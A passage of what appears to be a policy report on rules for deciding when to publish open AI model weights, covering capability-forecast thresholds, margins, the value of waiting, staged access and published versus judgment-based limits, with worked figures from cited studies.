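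Some people would also reject a release that passed this test if its chance of catastrophe were too high. METR gives the example of a developer that accepts less than a 1% risk of causing a catastrophe over its whole existence, and notes that most industries tolerate much less. In the last row of the table, the chance of a $200 billion attack is about 1%, so this release alone would reach that developer's limit.

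The result of the expected-value rule also depends on who applies it. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, distinguishes society's interests from those of a company, which counts its own profit and only the share of the harm it expects to bear. If that share is 5%, the company counts an expected harm of $491 million as about $25 million. A developer applying the rule to its own model would therefore need outside reviewers, or legal liability for much more of the harm.

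Commey's paper contains a formal version of the rule. The value of a release policy r is

W(r) = ∫₀^∞ e^(−ρt) [b_r(t) − H_r(t)] dt − I_r,

where b_r(t) and H_r(t) are the benefits and expected harm at time t, ρ is the rate at which later effects count for less, and I_r is a one-time loss. For open weights, I_r covers the cost of being unable to recall them.

Commey compared four release policies. Under the starting assumptions, early access for selected defenders followed by open weights scored highest, at −1.067, narrowly ahead of immediate release with safeguards at −1.112. Controlled access scored −1.459, and immediate release with few restrictions scored −1.955.

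But each policy was best under some assumptions. Controlled access was best in 18% of 2,048 combinations of inputs. This share fell to 8% when Commey narrowed the input ranges and rose to 32% with wider ranges. The inputs were illustrative, and these percentages are not probabilities that a policy is right. The model is more useful for finding which assumptions matter than for deciding about one release.

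A developer or regulator could combine the two rules by weighing harms and benefits in public when choosing the limit, the assumed budget and the margin, and then applying the forecast rule to each model. That way, they would make the disputed judgments before anyone knew which model those judgments would block.

### What the size of the gap adds

Two models can deserve different treatment even when their forecasts have the same upper end. Suppose that upper end is 45% for both, but one model scored 40% as shipped and the other 5%. The first model's shipped score was nearly right, while the second's was useless as evidence of what an attacker could build. Almost all of the second model's forecast depends on how it will respond to training, so there is much more room for error.

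One way to allow for this is to set the margin at half the forecast gap. The first model would get a margin of 2.5 points and pass at 47.5%. The second would get a margin of 20 points and fail at 65%. Half is an arbitrary choice, but it would not have been too cautious for Qwen3-32B or Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Later work on those models added about 90% and 55% of the original gap, though different scaffolds may explain some of this.

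A small gap is harder to interpret. It may mean that the model is near its limit, or at least hard to improve further because someone has already trained it well as an agent, as METR tentatively concluded about GPT-4. It may also mean that the evaluators did a poor job of eliciting the model's abilities. Weak elicitation is a much more likely explanation for a two-point gap when a model goes from 8% to 10% than when it goes from 45% to 47%.

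A margin based only on the size of the gap would be too small when training fails. For example, a model that went from 8% to 10% might get a margin of one point. Developers should set a minimum margin, and reduce it only if the same training method has worked on positive controls.

METR suggests asking whether another team could quickly and predictably raise the score. If a developer's own team spends a month on this and fails, METR considers that moderately good evidence that nobody else will make huge gains without a large effort. METR cautions that the team may have missed a simple trick, and that general progress may later make the improvement easy. Both problems are more serious for open weights, because many more people will look for the trick and can keep looking for years.

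### Why waiting has value

A developer can publish the weights of a closed model at any time, but cannot withdraw them afterwards if someone builds a dangerous agent with them. It therefore has a reason to wait for more information, even when the expected benefit of releasing today is greater than the expected harm.

In the first row of the harm table, releasing the model brings $300 million in benefits and $209 million in expected harm, a net gain of $91 million. Suppose the developer could instead spend $1 million on a full-scale training run that would show for certain whether an attacker could reach 50%.

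There is a 53% chance that the answer is no, in which case the expected harm would be only $40 million and the developer would release the model for a net gain of $260 million. If the answer is yes, the expected harm would be $400 million, and the developer would keep the weights private. The average gain is 0.53 × $260 million, or about $138 million. Before the costs of the test and the delay, this is $47 million better than releasing immediately.

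If each month of delay permanently loses $25 million of benefits, waiting is worthwhile for up to about three and a half months. A real experiment would leave some doubt, which would shorten the worthwhile wait. The wait could be longer if users could already get some of the benefits through an online service.

Waiting for test results is worth nothing if no possible result would change the decision, and worth little if another company is about to publish an equally capable model. Thinking Machines points out that a model held back today may become less risky as defences improve, so a decision to wait need not be permanent.

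### Opening access in stages

A developer can release a model in stages. It can start with an online service that it monitors, then let customers fine-tune the model on the developer's computers, and publish the weights last. At each stage it can learn something that helps it decide on the next.

During the first stage, customers will connect the model to their own scaffolds. If many of them get it to carry out long tasks, the evaluators' 8% figure was probably too low even for the unmodified model. The developer can also see how people try to misuse the model and close the accounts involved.

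Hosted fine-tuning provides evidence about how capable a model can become with further training. Thinking Machines' Tinker service, for example, lets customers choose their own data, training objectives and training procedure. Suppose the developer of the invented model offers such a service for three months. If a customer reaches 48% on a tenth of the attacker's budget, the upper end of the forecast should rise. If dozens of competent teams try to build agents and their scores level off at about 33%, the upper end should fall, perhaps far enough for the developer to release the weights.

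The second result would be weaker evidence than the first. Someone planning an attack might avoid a monitored service and wait for the weights, and ordinary customers would mostly train the model for office work or programming. The developer should therefore keep running its own tests on dangerous tasks during this period.

Other partial forms of access are less mature. Casper and colleagues describe splitting a model so that part of it runs on the user's device and the rest on the developer's server. Attackers may be able to reconstruct the part on the server, and nobody yet knows how hard this would be for a large model. Developers could also lock the model to particular hardware, but this would require specialised equipment that many users do not have.

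Early access can also give defenders time to prepare, if they can act quickly enough. Commey calculates the chance that a selected defender puts protection in place before attackers find an equivalent model and before the public release:

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

Here μ is the rate at which defenders deploy protection, λ is the rate at which attackers find a substitute, and τ is the length of the head start in years. With the values Commey uses as a starting point (μ = 2.5 and λ = 0.95), a one-year head start succeeds about 70% of the time. With slow defenders and fast attackers (μ = 0.5 and λ = 4), it succeeds only 11% of the time, and even an unlimited head start would barely raise that figure.

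Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages. According to Tse and colleagues, vetted security partners tested the model first, Z.ai then offered wider access through an online service, and it published the weights after completing its safety evaluations.

Stages are useful only if a bad result can stop the process. Thinking Machines says its stages do not lead automatically to open weights, but it has not yet decided what evidence would justify moving to the next stage or what should stop the process. A developer could decide this before the first stage. For the invented model, it could commit to releasing the weights only if the upper end of the updated forecast, plus the margin, fell below 50%.

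### Fixed thresholds and holistic judgment

The main argument for publishing the limit, tasks, budget, confidence level and margin in advance is that a developer that has already seen a forecast of 39% to 60% can easily find reasons to raise the limit to 65% or assume a smaller budget.

METR warns that developers may face intense pressure to design new tests that give the result they want. Published limits let people compare companies. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when to publish weights, so one company could freely release a model that another considered too dangerous.

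OpenAI combines thresholds with judgment. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, the company sets "indicative thresholds" for automated tests in advance. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, then considers the scores together with other evidence, such as expert testing and the quality of the evaluations. It can recommend more research before deciding. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, with oversight from a board committee.

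A fixed threshold can lead to the wrong decision if the test is faulty. The invented model could have scored 27% because it found leaked answers online, or because a bug in the scoring program rejected correct ones. A benchmark may also be a poor measure of the danger it is meant to detect. OpenAI notes that some tests can help rule out a dangerous capability, but that a high score on them does not prove the model has it.

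Judgment can lead to more caution as well as less. OpenAI gathered more evidence before it placed Astra at its highest cybersecurity threshold, according to *Path to Astra*. Tse and colleagues also favour holistic judgment. They would consider where people will use a model, who might misuse it, what it can do and how well society could withstand the harm. Whether a given score was acceptable could then depend on whether most companies had patched their software that year.

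These arguments show that a score should not decide release by itself, but they do not justify letting a developer keep its thresholds private or relax them freely after seeing the results. OpenAI already accepts some limits of this kind. If another company releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce its own, but only if it says so publicly, judges that overall risk will not meaningfully increase and stays more protective than the other company.

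A developer could apply the same approach to releasing weights. Its staff could use their judgment to block a model that passed the published rule, for example because they doubted the training data. To release a model that failed, they would have to publish their reasons and get an outside review first. This difference makes sense because the developer can reverse a mistaken delay but not a mistaken release.

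Thresholds would still need to change as tests become outdated. In its review of the gpt-oss study, METR suggests that developers update their thresholds regularly and share the new ones with the public or outside reviewers before running any evaluation that uses them. A developer could then replace a benchmark that had become too easy without being able to choose a new threshold for a model it had already tested.

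In November 2026, OpenAI called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, in *People must remain in control of the future*. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the proposal would require safeguards before each increase in capability. Companies could hardly hold one another to an agreement on such limits without thresholds that outsiders can check.

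### What strict rules would cost

Supporters of open models can object that a rule based on what fine-tuning could achieve would stop strong models from being released. Almost any good language model could become a capable agent with enough training, so the upper end of its forecast capability would exceed any reasonable limit. The public would lose the benefits of open weights to research, competition and defence because of harms that might never happen.

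Releasing weights has real benefits. Researchers need them to study how a model works internally, and Thinking Machines says people learned from open weights how easily refusals can be removed. Without strong open models, expertise in training and running AI could become concentrated in a few companies.

The economic benefits of open-weight AI are hard to measure. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of its economic effects and relied on comparisons, such as an estimate that open-source software adds about 2.2% to GDP in the long run. Evidence of harm was also limited in 2024. The NTIA concluded that year that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), but recommended preparing to monitor the models and to act as they became more capable.

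The argument about defence is the hardest to answer with a simple rule. Commey points out that withholding a model delays only those who cannot get an equivalent elsewhere. The paper initially assumes that a sophisticated attacker has a 61% chance of finding a substitute within a year, while an ordinary defender has a 50% chance. If the model is equally useful to both, releasing it helps the defender more than the attacker. With different rates, Commey finds that the attacker gains 3.7 times as much as the defender. Less skilled attackers usually have no substitute, so they gain almost the full benefit of a release.

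A non-agentic model complicates the release decision, because defenders and attackers both have to fine-tune it before it is much use as an agent. Commey found that immediate release with safeguards was better than giving defenders a head start only if defenders could use the model before sophisticated attackers could. A hospital with two IT staff is unlikely to fine-tune the model for security work before a criminal group fine-tunes it for attacks. The hospital would probably have to wait for a security company to build an agent.

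The need for fine-tuning may deter casual attackers, much as a removable safeguard does. The shipped model's low score should therefore carry some weight in the expected-value rule, even though it puts no limit on what a skilled attacker could build. It should carry much less weight once someone publishes a fine-tuned version that anyone can download.

The objection is strongest against a limit on general agency, which would block models because they could learn to book flights or repair software. A limit on dangerous tasks would still let a developer publish a model that becomes an excellent office assistant, as long as fine-tuning on the assumed budget would not also make it an effective attacker. Separating useful skills from dangerous ones will be harder in cybersecurity than in biology, because ordinary programming skill is useful for attacks.

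A developer could also make an exception when an existing open-weight model is equally capable with the same fine-tuning budget, as long as the developer limited the total increase over several releases.

Under the Concordia AI framework, a developer should release weights without restrictions only if the remaining risk is broadly acceptable for both the original model and the modified versions people might make. If the risk is higher but tolerable, the developer restricts or stages access. If the model crosses a red line, the developer suspends its release. Z.ai's involvement in the framework suggests that companies can accept this kind of rule and still publish strong models.

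Staged access would preserve some of the benefits of open release for a model that failed the forecast rule. Outside researchers could study the model under supervision, and companies could fine-tune it through a hosted service. Staged access would not help people who need to keep sensitive data on their own computers, work without an internet connection or avoid depending on one supplier. They would have to use a weaker open model or wait, and a developer or regulator should weigh that loss when deciding how strict the limit should be.
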